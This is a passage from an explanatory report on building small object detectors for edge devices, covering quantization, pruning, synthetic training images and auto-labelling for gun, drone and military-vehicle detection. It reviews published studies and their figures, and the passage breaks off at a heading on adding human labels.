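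Using even fewer bits is much riskier, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. *MiLSD* (2026) describes a detector for straight lines that scored 10.6 at full precision and 10.0 at 8 bits. At 4 bits it scored 0.7, or 6.9 with quantization-aware training.

### Is 8 bits worth it?

Rey, Bernardos and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models for Deployment*, trained two YOLOv8 models on 6,000 drone images of a small ground robot in an indoor test room. These are their results on a Jetson Orin Nano, with quantization after training:

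| Model | Bits | mAP | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smaller) | 32 | 0.842 | 37.0 |
| YOLOv8n | 16 | 0.844 | 40.0 |
| YOLOv8n | 8 | 0.719 | 44.9 |
| YOLOv8s (larger) | 32 | 0.861 | 27.0 |
| YOLOv8s | 16 | 0.862 | 37.9 |
| YOLOv8s | 8 | 0.797 | 41.2 |

The smaller model lost 12 points at 8 bits, even though finding one type of robot in one room is an easy task. It did better at 16 bits, where it was more accurate than the larger model at 8 bits and almost as fast. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the team could not get the models to work properly at 16 or 8 bits. The models became less accurate but no faster, so the team kept them at 32 bits, where they processed only seven or eight frames a second.

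An 8-bit model can even be slower than a higher-precision version. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO12 on a desktop graphics card, and the 8-bit version was slightly slower than the 16-bit one at every size. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on two Jetson boards, and their image-processing parts took 1.15 to 4.66 times as long after being reduced to 8 bits.

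Some chips, such as the Coral board's accelerator, run only 8-bit models. Even where 32 bits is an option, a larger model at 8 bits can score higher than a smaller one at 32 bits and take up less memory. Le and colleagues' mid-sized model scored 43.7 at 8 bits with quantization-aware training, while their smallest model scored 42.6 at 32 bits and took up 2.7 times as much space. Developers therefore have to compare combinations of model, precision and board.

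### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, often those closest to zero, and usually involves some retraining afterwards. Setting scattered weights to zero makes the stored file easier to compress, but many chips still spend time multiplying by the zeros. Removing whole filters makes the model faster on ordinary hardware, but this is harder to do without losing accuracy.

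Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the full set of scores that a larger "teacher" gives each image, which contains more information than a single correct label. For example, a fairly high "pistol" score for an image of a phone indicates that the two look similar. But the student is still a small model, and *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports that small models make a different mix of mistakes from large ones. The study measured how unequal a model's accuracy was across classes, with 0 meaning equal accuracy for all. A model with 4.7 million weights scored 0.087, while one with 22,000 scored 0.257 and performed poorly on many of the harder classes.

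### What a small average loss can hide

Research on this problem began with pruned image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared groups of pruned and unpruned models and identified the images where the two groups' most common answers differed. This and related work found that overall accuracy hardly changed, while a few classes and unusual images accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. *Compress and Compare* (2024) gives an extreme example, a face classifier with 99% of its weights pruned. It made 65% more errors on faces labelled "not male" and 146% more on those labelled "male", which were rare in the data.

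Some of this harm may be avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) examines small models that detect attacks in network traffic. Most of the uneven damage in those models came from a layer-by-layer pruning method, whereas the standard method for large image models leaves the first layer intact. Pruning itself still caused a smaller loss, and the study does not overturn the earlier results for image models.

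The evidence on how 8-bit quantization affects rare classes is weaker. *CropCop* (2026) describes a classifier for 120 plant-health classes. Quantization lowered its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points overall, but by 0.48 points when every class counted equally. The larger drop suggests that rare classes suffered more, but its 95% range runs from a loss of 1.10 points to a gain of 0.11, so it could be chance. Several classes had only 7 to 30 test images, and with seven images a single extra mistake lowers a class's recall by 14 points.

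Detectors also lose more accuracy on some classes than on others, at least at very low precision. *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) reports that when a detector used a mix of 3 to 6 bits, its mAP fell by 15–18% for people and 4–6% for helmets, probably because people vary much more in shape and clothing. That matters for a product like Omnilert's, which looks for a person before it looks for a gun.

Small objects are the best-documented weak point. Le and colleagues also tested their models on VisDrone, a set of aerial images full of small, crowded objects. Shrinking their smallest model cut its average precision by about a third for large objects, from 42.2 to 27.3, and by about two thirds for small ones, from 6.6 to 2.3. Quantization-aware training raised the scores to 31.9 for large objects and 4.1 for small ones. A distant drone, or a gun that covers 15 pixels after resizing, is a small object by this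 measure.

Image noise, which cameras produce in dim light, adds to the accuracy lost by shrinking a model. In Karimov and colleagues' tests, the smallest YOLO12 model scored 0.405 on clean images at 32 bits and 0.333 at 8 bits. With mild noise, the scores fell to about 0.306 and 0.235, so the 8-bit model lost 29% of its accuracy and the 32-bit one 25%. Blur affected both versions about equally. Calibrating on a mixture of clean and degraded images made little difference for most models. It made the largest model more robust to noise, but the model lost some accuracy on clean images.

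Compression can also shift the confidence scores, which mAP may not reveal because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If every score fell by a fifth, the mAP would stay the same, but a gun that used to score 0.6 would score 0.48 and no longer pass a threshold of 0.5. Rey and colleagues discarded detections scoring below 0.5 before calculating mAP, and Shrestha discarded those below 0.25, so part of the losses they measured may come from objects that the models still found but scored too low. A lower threshold could recover some of those objects. Developers need to choose the threshold again after compressing the model.

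### Mismatches between training and the device

Some conversion problems are obvious. Shrestha tried four ways of converting EfficientDet-Lite2 for the Jetson Nano, and each failed because of an operation the conversion software could not handle. The only solution was to use a different detector on that board. A more dangerous problem is a conversion that appears to succeed but produces a model that gives worse answers.

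Resizing is a common cause. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a pistol might be 90 pixels wide and 60 high. If the training software shrank each frame evenly to fit a 640-pixel square and filled the empty space with grey bars, the model learned from pistols of about 30 by 20 pixels. If the device stretches the frame to fill the square instead, the pistol becomes 30 pixels wide and 36 high, which makes it taller than it is wide.

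Colour order causes similar trouble. Some image libraries store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others in the order blue, green, red. If the training software and the device use different orders, the model receives red objects as blue. It may still detect many objects by their shape, so a quick demonstration may not reveal the error.

Jafari and colleagues avoided such differences by preparing every training clip with the same code that runs on the drone. Calibration images need the same preparation, or the software will measure the wrong ranges.

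If a chip does not support an operation, the conversion software may move it to the main processor, which is slower, or the developer may replace it with an approximation, which can also change the results. Le and colleagues tried an existing integer approximation of GELU, a function that many modern models apply to their activations. It had worked in image classifiers, but it reduced the mAP of their smallest detector from 42.0 to 0.0. With a better approximation, the detector scored 41.3.

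Shrestha tried to prevent the software from quantizing the KV260's sensitive layers by listing their names, but the software had already renamed them, so the list had no effect and no warning appeared. On the Coral board, the program had to copy each result immediately because the memory holding it could change before the program finished reading.

### Testing the compiled model on the device

Developers should test the final compiled model on the actual board, using the camera's own image-preparation code. They can run the same labelled images through the original and compiled models, then compare misses and false alarms at the chosen threshold for each class, object size and lighting condition. It is sensible to repeat the test after changing the board, conversion software or firmware, since any of these can change the compiled model.

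Checking a supplier's claim that compression preserved accuracy requires accuracy figures from before and after. In *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection*, Boddu and Mukherjee (2025) describe their 8-bit model's accuracy on a Raspberry Pi 5 as robust, but they give no accuracy score for either the 8-bit model or the 32-bit original. Their example images don't allow a comparison either, because they show the 32-bit model detecting a police vehicle and the 8-bit model detecting an ambulance. They also give the 8-bit model's processing time as 28.2 ms in one place and 183 ms in another.

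Labelled images from the site may be scarce, especially ones with guns, but the comparison method from the 2019 pruning study needs no labels. A developer can run the original and compressed versions of the model on ordinary footage from the building's own cameras and have someone look at the frames where their outputs differ. This shows where compression has changed the model's behaviour, though it will not reveal mistakes that both versions make. A few staged walks with a replica gun would extend the check to real detections.

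## Can synthetic images stand in for real ones in training?

Synthetic images can partly make up for a shortage of real ones, but a detector trained only on synthetic images usually performs much worse on real ones. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the synthetic-to-real gap. Adding even a few real images to the training set often closes most of it.

Better training images are especially useful for edge devices because they improve a small model without making it slower. The device does the same calculations whichever images the developer trained the model on.

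The scores below are mAP, or average precision where there is only one class, on a scale of 0 to 100. Unless stated otherwise, they use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### Why real images of threats are scarce

Few security cameras record an armed attack. In *Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data*, Waite, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that public surveillance footage was mostly low quality and cut into short clips. Films show plenty of guns, but rarely from the angle of a security camera, where a handgun can look like a plain rectangle, much like a phone.

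Other collections have similar problems. *CCTV-Gun* (2023) describes a set of 9,100 pictures from online gun catalogues and advertisements. According to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile against a plain background, filling the picture. Such pictures do little to train a detector to recognise a gun that is 45 pixels wide in a dim corridor.

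Researchers can stage an attack, but this takes a lot of work. Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues recorded one with three cameras at the University of Seville for *Real-time gun detection in CCTV* (2020). They needed permission from the university and its security staff, and labelled more than 5,000 images by hand.

Military images are often secret, and some drone images are dangerous to collect, for example in a storm. A new type of drone or vehicle may also appear before anyone has many photographs of it.

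### How developers make the images and their labels

The most established method is to render 3D models. The developer places a model of a gun or vehicle in a virtual scene, using a game engine such as Unity or a 3D program such as Blender, and the software draws the scene from a virtual camera. Because the software stores the position of every object, it can also produce the bounding boxes. Once the scene exists, producing labelled images takes little time. Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, rendered 500 labelled images of warehouse pallets in about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

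Automatic boxes still need checking. In Waite and colleagues' project, the boxes from Unreal Engine 4 often cut off the attacker's hand or foot, so the team made a second version of each image with each object in a single flat colour and calculated the box from the coloured pixels. Hand-drawn boxes can be worse. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (Wisniewski, Rana and colleagues, 2024) shows a real test image whose box fits the drone so badly that a more accurate prediction counts as an error.

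Compositing means cutting out an object and pasting it into a photograph. The background is real, and the developer knows the object's bounding box because they chose where to paste it. But the object may be sharper than its surroundings or lit from the wrong side. A newer variant, inpainting, uses a generative model to paint the object into the photograph and blend it with the scene.

Diffusion models can also generate the whole picture. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. This method needs no 3D model, but a general-purpose diffusion model may not be able to draw a particular type of armoured vehicle until the developer fine-tunes it on real examples. The pictures also come without boxes, which a person or another model has to add.

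Developers using any of these methods can apply domain randomization, which means deliberately varying the light, textures, poses, camera angles and backgrounds widely. The aim is to cover a range wide enough to include real scenes. Only some versions keep the scene plausible. Bay and colleagues' most random images included materials such as animal fur and artificial grass, and objects such as wheelchairs and televisions.

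### Artefacts that become shortcuts

A detector learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, even if the difference comes from the way the developer made them. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, give a simplified model of this for a classifier with two classes, A and B:

weight of a feature for class A ∝ its average strength in A − its average strength in B

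Suppose a developer pastes pistols into corridor photographs, leaving a faint, sharp outline around each one, but uses ordinary photographs of phones. The outline's strength averages 0.9 in the pistol images and 0 in the phone images, so its weight is proportional to the difference, 0.9. The shape of a pistol grip might average 0.6 in the pistol images, where a hand often hides it, and 0.2 in the phone images, a difference of 0.4. The classifier then relies more on the outline than on the grip, but the outline is missing from real camera images.

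Pasting in the phones the same way would make the outline equally strong in both classes, so its weight would be zero. Harmless objects therefore belong in the synthetic images too. The download page for the Seville images, deepknowledge-us' *US Real time gun detection in CCTV An open problem dataset*, lists a smartphone alongside nine guns and a knife.

Rendered images also tend to have cleaner edges and less varied fine texture than photographs, so developers often add noise, blur and lens effects. In Wisniewski and colleagues' tests, adding noise raised the score on one real dataset from 63.0 to 66.7, while imitating JPEG compression made no clear difference.

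### Fifteen military vehicles and a few photographs

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared several kinds of synthetic image. They collected 959 web photographs of 15 types of vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the Boxer troop carrier. They set aside 449 for testing and trained a detector on either 8 or 24 photographs of each type.

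The team used the same 8 or 24 photographs to fine-tune the diffusion model FLUX.1 separately for each type of vehicle. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. Each fine-tuned model generated 150 pictures from varied text descriptions. A general-purpose detector drew a box around the "military vehicle" in each picture, and the vehicle's type was known from which model had generated the picture.

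For a guided version, the team rendered 3D models of the vehicles, extracted their outlines and made the diffusion model follow those outlines. This fixed each vehicle's position and angle, so the team could reuse the bounding boxes from the renderings. The renderings, also 150 per type, served as a third kind of synthetic image.

These are the average scores from three training runs:

| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
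|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Renderings only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Guided diffusion only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real + diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real + guided diffusion | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real + renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real + diffusion + renderings | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real + guided diffusion + renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

(The "diffusion only" rows still depend on real photographs, because the team used them to fine-tune the diffusion models.)

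With 8 real photographs per type, diffusion images added 8.0 points and the best mixture added 19.8. With 24, the gains shrank to 2.8 and 6.2. The best mixture with 8 photographs scored about the same as 24 photographs alone, so all of the synthetic images together helped about as much as 16 more photographs per type, or 240 in total. Collecting those photographs is probably easier than obtaining 15 detailed 3D models if they are on the web, but synthetic images may be the only option if just eight photographs per type exist.

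Renderings scored worst on their own but helped more than unguided diffusion images when mixed with real photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues think this is because the renderings covered more angles. The diffusion model tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, even when the description specified another angle. Guidance corrected this and raised the score of the mixture with 8 real photographs by 5.1 points. With 24 real photographs, its effect was too small and inconsistent to be clear.

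In the "8 photographs" setup, the team also used 10 real validation photographs per type to choose the best version of each detector, so someone with only eight photographs in total might do worse. Most of the test photographs are close-ups in which the vehicles were easy to find, and the gains came mainly from telling similar types apart. Vehicles filmed from a drone would look smaller and often be partly hidden, and the experiment does not show how much synthetic images would help in that case.

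### A drone detector trained on renderings

Wisniewski and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector without any real drone images. They rendered 5,000 training images of five DJI drones in front of panoramic photographs, varying the camera position and zoom, and tested the detector on three public sets of real drone video. They compared their results with an earlier benchmark by Isaac-Medina and colleagues, who had trained a separate detector on real images from each set.

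| Real test set | Trained on renderings | Trained on real images from the same set |
|---|---|---|
| MAV-VID | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Drone-vs-Bird | 49.8 | 63.2 |
| Anti-UAV | 67.8 | 97.7 |

The result on MAV-VID is impressive, but Wisniewski and colleagues describe that dataset as the most straightforward of the three. Drone-vs-Bird has more complex backgrounds, whereas most backgrounds in the renderings were sky. Anti-UAV includes night scenes and has text and crosshairs on the image, but the renderings had no on-screen markings or true night scenes.

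The detector trained on renderings was particularly weak on distant drones, a problem that the headline figure of 97.0 does not show. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it scored 0.0 on small objects in Anti-UAV, while the detector trained on real images scored 52.3. Even on MAV-VID, their scores for small objects were 5.8 and 15.4 respectively.

The detector also relied on real images, because it started from weights trained on COCO's everyday photographs. This is common practice, and most other detectors in this section started the same way. "Trained only on synthetic data" usually means the developer used no real images of the target.

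However, the comparison favours the detectors trained on real images, because each was tested on the same kind of video it was trained on. Detectors trained on real images can also do badly on images from another source. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a detector that other researchers trained on Drone-vs-Bird and tested on Anti-UAV. It scored 54.2, below the 67.8 for the detector trained on renderings, although the test images may have differed. Altering the training images, partly by combining several into a mosaic, raised its score to 78.7.

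Scores levelled off at about 5,000 rendered images, and 15,000 did no better. Placing the camera farther away raised the score on Drone-vs-Bird to 53.6, probably because that set has more small drones, but lowered it on MAV-VID to 88.0. Adding birds to the renderings was meant to help with Drone-vs-Bird but lowered the score there from 49.7 to 40.3, and nobody has established why.

A more recent project at the German Aerospace Center used far more images. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025), in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, trained detectors on about 131,000 varied renderings and 5,200 public photographs, and tested them on their own footage. A standard YOLOv5 model trained on these images missed 24% of drones in front of buildings and 38% in front of trees, compared with 46% and 75% when trained on about 10,000 simpler renderings. But the team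 added the photographs and changed the renderings together, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Synthetic guns

Open collections of synthetic gun images can be large, and *YouTube-GDD* (2022) describes one with 35,000. But few experiments have tested whether training on such images improves detection in real footage.

Waite and colleagues trained a small YOLOv8 model on 71 combinations of real and synthetic images and tested each version on 100 real images from online videos. They labelled the whole attacker as well as the gun, so that the system could follow a person whose gun was briefly hidden. For detecting attackers, the best version trained only on synthetic images scored 20.1. Training on 300 real images gave a score of 52.1, and training on synthetic images first and then the same 300 real ones gave 60.6.

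That best mixture is not typical. In Waite and colleagues' results table, only six of the 42 mixtures scored higher for attackers than the same number of real images alone. This does not support their statement that synthetic images followed by real ones consistently beat real images alone. Training on 500 real images also gave a lower score than training on 100, which suggests that chance had a large effect. The highest of 71 scores on only 100 test images is probably too high.

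The results for the gun itself are more encouraging. The model trained on 300 real images found almost no guns and scored 0.2, while one trained on a mixture of the same real images and synthetic ones scored 33.1. Synthetic images may therefore help most with small objects that the model cannot learn from a few hundred real examples. But 33.1 is still a low score. When the team tried to follow attackers through six real videos, their best system had a recall of 35% and a precision of 67%.

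Salazar González and colleagues in Seville designed a test closer to a real installation. They trained on synthetic images and on footage from two cameras, then tested on 1,031 images from a third camera at a building entrance. They also ran the detector on 20,260 images from the third camera on a normal day, when every detection would be a false alarm. They report that training in two stages improved on earlier weapon detectors.

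However, all three cameras recorded the same staged attack, so the test provides little evidence of how a detector would perform in other buildings or with other people or weapons. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* also criticises the footage for showing unnatural poses. A detector could perform well on this footage and still perform poorly when a real attacker holds a gun differently.

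Some suppliers prefer real footage. Omnilert's *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches* argues that real footage captures the unpredictability of real situations, but that synthetic images are useful for starting a project when real ones are limited. The article is marketing, but Waite and colleagues also found that synthetic gun images are a poor replacement for real ones.

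### Tests outside the training conditions

A synthetic image is most useful when it prepares the detector for something the real training set lacks. Bay and colleagues tested this with warehouse pallets, using 160 real training photographs and three sets of 500 renderings, which they called realistic, half-realistic and random. One set of 20 test photographs resembled the real training photographs, and another 20 showed pallets with different colours and angles and more objects in the way.

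None of the renderings could replace the real photographs. When renderings were mixed with real photographs, half-realistic ones helped most on the familiar test and random ones helped most on the unfamiliar test. Training on renderings first and real photographs afterwards usually worked better than mixing them from the start. The team repeated the training ten times for each setting but had only 40 test photographs, and some differences were no larger than the variation between runs. They call their findings descriptive rather than definitive.

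*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) is less favourable to synthetic images. Hutter-Mironovova trained a YOLOv8s model to run on a Jetson Orin NX. The real training images showed plastic fruit. One test set had 100 images with the same kind of fruit and background, and the other had 100 images of real fruit on a new background.

| Training images | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
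|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 100 real | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 5,000 synthetic | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 synthetic + 50 real | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 5,000 synthetic + 50 real | 97.5 | 73.7 |
| 1,000 synthetic + 100 real | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| 5,000 synthetic + 100 real | 98.4 | 68.0 |

Hutter-Mironovova concludes that mixing real and synthetic images makes the detector more robust. The mixtures did beat synthetic images alone, but on the unfamiliar test none beat 50 real images. Switching from YOLOv8s to the newer YOLO26s, trained on those 50 images, raised the score to 80.4, a larger gain than any mixture gave.

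### Variety or realism?

Developers with a limited budget have to decide whether to make their synthetic images more realistic or more varied. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), reports that several studies found variety more effective. This weakens the case for diffusion models, whose main attraction is realism.

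The pallet experiment fits that view for unfamiliar conditions, but the drone experiment does not. Wisniewski and colleagues tried replacing their realistic backgrounds with random patterns and, separately, adding unrelated objects to the scene. Neither change gave a significant improvement. They also cite a study in which more realistic images worked better.

Mital and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, offer a way to decide, feature by feature, whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones. They trained a detector on night-time infrared images of eight vehicle types, all facing in roughly one of two opposite directions, and tested it on vehicles turned by about 90 degrees. Adding renderings of the missing angles to the training images raised the detector's score from 90.0 to 94.6.

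The team then looked for why the detector still confused vehicle types. They covered random parts of each vehicle's image about 1,000 times and recorded how the detector's scores changed, which showed the parts it relied on. If two types shared a misleading feature, the team made that part of the 3D model less realistic or more varied. If a feature distinguished the two types, the team made it more realistic or more prominent. These changes raised the score to 96.1.

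The extra gain is small, and the real training and test images came from the same recordings, so the camera and surroundings hardly differed between them. But the principle would also suit a gun detector, where the developer could model the grip and barrel carefully and vary the clothing, walls and lighting widely.

### Why do a few real images help so much?

In the fruit study, adding 50 real images to 1,000 synthetic ones raised the score on the familiar test from 62.6 to 97.4. Hofmeijer and colleagues treat the size of such gains as an open question and discuss several possible explanations. Real images may keep the model from relying on shortcuts, because a cue that exists only in renderings stops working once training includes real examples. They may also compensate for errors in the simulated camera or scene.

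Another possible explanation is that a few real images are enough to adjust how the network combines simple patterns, whereas relearning the patterns themselves would take many more. Early layers of the network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into objects. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in the later layers.

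Part of the gain may come from how researchers design these tests. The real training images usually come from the same source as the test images, so they also teach the detector what that camera, building or website looks like. The fruit study gives a rough idea of how much this matters, since its 50 real images added 34.8 points on the familiar test but only 18.2 on the unfamiliar one.

For a school or an army unit, the source of the real images therefore matters as much as their number. Web photographs of vehicles tend to be clear close-ups and may do little to prepare a detector for a shaking camera at long range. A few hundred images from the site's own cameras, including staged ones with replica weapons, would probably be more useful. The developer also needs to keep some of these out of training to test the detector.

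More simulation cannot remove this need, because designers can only vary what they think of. Wisniewski and colleagues varied the camera position, zoom and lighting, but the test images also contained crosshairs and on-screen text, which were absent from the training images. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that some real-world variation may be impossible to predict, so developers may never close the synthetic-to-real gap completely.

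## What happens when one model labels the training data for another?

A small detector trained on a large model's labels learns from the wrong labels as well as the right ones. On everyday photographs, it can perform almost as well as a detector trained on human labels. On driving scenes and rare objects, it does much worse and may fail to detect some classes at all. If the large model also labels the test images, these failures can be missing from the test results.

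This practice is usually called auto-labelling. Unlike rendered images, real footage does not come with labels, and a building's cameras produce far more of it than people can label by hand.

### How auto-labelling works

The developer gives a large model, the labeller, a set of unlabelled images and a list of class names such as "pistol" and "phone". The labeller is usually a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text and can therefore search for objects from a name or description. It draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a confidence score. Software saves the boxes that score above a threshold, and the developer trains a small detector on them as if a person had drawn them.

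Only the small detector goes on the device, because the labeller is too slow. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the labeller SAM 3 at 2.9 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is more powerful than the Orin Nano. YOLO11m processed images of about the same size at 80 frames a second.

### The Voxel51 study

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison with human labels. All four researchers work at Voxel51, which sells tools for managing image data and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

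The researchers used three labellers (YOLO-World, YOLOE and Grounding DINO) at many thresholds to produce 169 sets of labels. They then trained six types of small detector from scratch in 445 runs and tested them on other images that people had labelled.

The table gives the labellers' best agreement with human labels as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall: 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false detections + misses). A perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the mAP of YOLO11n, the smallest detector, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. YOLO-World produced its machine-made training labels at a threshold of 0.2, the most reliable setting overall.

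| Dataset | Best F1 of any labeller | YOLO11n, human labels | YOLO11n, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (20 everyday classes) | 0.79 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| COCO (80 everyday classes) | 0.64 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| BDD (10 classes in driving scenes) | 0.50 | 43.4 | 27.1 |
| LVIS (1,203 classes, many rare) | 0.22 | 8.7 | 5.9 |

Griffin and colleagues think the labelling models did badly on BDD because its driving views differ from their training images. Security camera footage, with its high angle and dim light, may differ just as much. The BDD results are therefore probably a better guide to threat detection than the VOC or COCO results.

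The BDD average also hides complete failures. YOLO11n scored 31.3 for the class "rider" and 32.0 for "motor" (motorcycles) when trained on human labels, but 0.0 for both when trained on YOLO-World's labels. Some labellers did not label these classes at all, perhaps because the names are ambiguous. Griffin and colleagues suggest more descriptive names but did not test them.

Using a model to label training data could save a great deal of time and money. The four training sets contain 3.4 million labelled objects. Griffin and colleagues estimate that drawing the boxes by hand would take 6,703 hours, or cost about $124,000 from a commercial service. YOLO-World took 1.27 hours on a rented graphics card and cost $1.18, though these figures cover only one labelling run and exclude checking and trials of different thresholds. The estimate of hours for hand labelling may be too low, because it assumes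 seven seconds per box. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, a study of pedestrians in street scenes, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of 44 seconds.

A gun detector's training set is usually much smaller. At the same commercial price of 3.6 cents per box, 5,000 boxes would cost $180, so a developer with a few thousand gun images has little reason not to use human labels. Auto-labelling saves more when someone would otherwise have to search through months of footage for phones, tools and other harmless objects.

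Griffin and colleagues also point out that a developer could spend the savings on a larger detector. YOLO11s with machine-made labels scored 76.8 on VOC, slightly more than YOLO11n with human labels. But it took twice as long to process an image, which may be too slow for an edge device.

### Why a high threshold makes things worse

It seems sensible to keep only the labels with the highest confidence scores. Griffin and colleagues found that this backfires. These are the results for YOLO-World's labels on VOC, where people had labelled 40,058 objects:

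| Threshold | Labels | Precision of labels | Recall of labels | mAP of YOLO11n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60,026 | 60% | 89% | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 40,028 | 79% | 79% | 68.1 |
| 0.8 | 23,872 | 94% | 56% | 61.2 |

The labels made at the 0.8 threshold were the most precise but produced the worst detector. This was true of all 11 combinations of labeller and dataset that the team compared at these thresholds. In the most extreme case, Grounding DINO produced only 655 labels for BDD's 70,000 images. About 96% of those labels were correct, but the detector trained on them scored 0.0.

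A very low threshold can also make the detector worse. At 0.2, Grounding DINO produced 147,976 labels for VOC, of which only 24% were correct, and the detector trained on them scored lower than one trained on labels produced at 0.5. The best threshold depends on the labeller, and a developer needs some human labels to find it.

### What each type of error teaches the small model

A labeller can miss an object, give it the wrong class, draw its box badly or label an object that isn't there.

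Objects that the labeller misses harm training because the training software treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. Developers sometimes use this deliberately. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector whose training images include phones, wallets and bank cards without any labels. If the model detects a weapon in one of these images, the software counts it as an error and adjusts the model to make such detections less likely. The software makes the same adjustment when a labeller misses a pistol, so the small model learns to ignore the pistol.

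A wrong class can be worse, because if the labeller calls a pistol a phone, the small model learns to report similar pistols as harmless objects. An invented object, such as a cordless drill labelled "pistol", teaches the model to raise false alarms. A loose box, such as one that includes the whole forearm, teaches the model to place its own boxes badly. The model may still find the gun, but a second-stage classifier that examines only the contents of the box will receive an image with more sleeve and less gun.

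Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, added random errors to COCO's training labels and measured how much their detector's score fell. With the original labels, it scored 37.4, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. At an error rate of 20%, wrong classes lowered the score by 2.4 points, imprecise boxes by 2.0, missing labels by 1.3 and labels for nonexistent objects by 0.9. All four together, each at 20%, lowered it by 10.8 points, more than the sum of the separate losses.

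### Random errors and blind spots

These results suggest that removing labels at random, as Ryoo and colleagues did, is fairly harmless. But a labeller tends to miss the same kinds of object repeatedly.

Suppose the training images contain 1,000 pistols, of which 200 are dark and distant. If the labelling model misses 200 pistols at random, about 40 of them will be dark and distant. The small model still gets about four correct examples of each kind of pistol for every wrong one, so it mostly learns the right answer. If the labelling model instead misses all 200 dark, distant pistols and no others, its recall is still 80%, but the small model learns to treat dark, distant pistols as background. Adding more footage labelled by the same model only reinforces the mistake.

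In one of Griffin and colleagues' example images, a night-time traffic scene, the labellers left out a few cars and a bus that were partly hidden behind other vehicles.

A small model does not copy every error the labeller makes, though. For buses in VOC, YOLO11n scored 84.2 when trained on YOLO-World's labels and 82.5 when trained on human ones. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the labeller scored 35.1 and the small detector scored 39.2, though the detector had also trained on some human labels, which may explain part of its lead. Errors can partly cancel out during training if they are scattered, but not if the labeller makes the same one every time.

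### When the labeller also marks the test

Suppose a test set contains 100 real pistols, 30 of them dark and distant, and ten cordless drills. The labeller finds the 70 easy pistols, misses the other 30 and labels all ten drills as pistols. A developer compares two detectors:

- Detector A learned from the same labeller. It finds 63 of the easy pistols and none of the dark ones, and reports nine drills as pistols.
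- Detector B learned from human labels. It finds 63 of the easy pistols and 20 of the dark ones, and ignores the drills.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, machine-labelled test | 100% | 76% |
| Recall, machine-labelled test | 90% | 79% |
| Precision, correct labels | 88% | 100% |
| Recall, correct labels | 63% | 83% |

A scores almost perfectly on the machine-labelled test because it repeats the labeller's mistakes, which the test counts as correct. The test also counts the 20 dark pistols that B found as false detections. A developer who relied on this test would install the worse detector.

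Something similar happened with human labels in KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. Its original labellers marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel the images to include every visible object, which increased the number of labelled objects by 60%. YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels, scored 74.7 on them and 26.7 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook YOLOv8-L.

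Part of YOLOv8-L's fall is due to the new rule about what to label, and rankings on the other three datasets changed little. But KITTI shows how much a score can depend on the training and test labels having the same omissions.

The same problem could affect weapon datasets. *ArmFormer* (2025) describes 8,097 weapon images, divided into training, validation and test sets. Their outlines come from a semi-automated process that used SAM 2, an earlier version of SAM 3. The less carefully people corrected those outlines, the more a test score measures agreement with SAM 2.

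### Adding a few human labels

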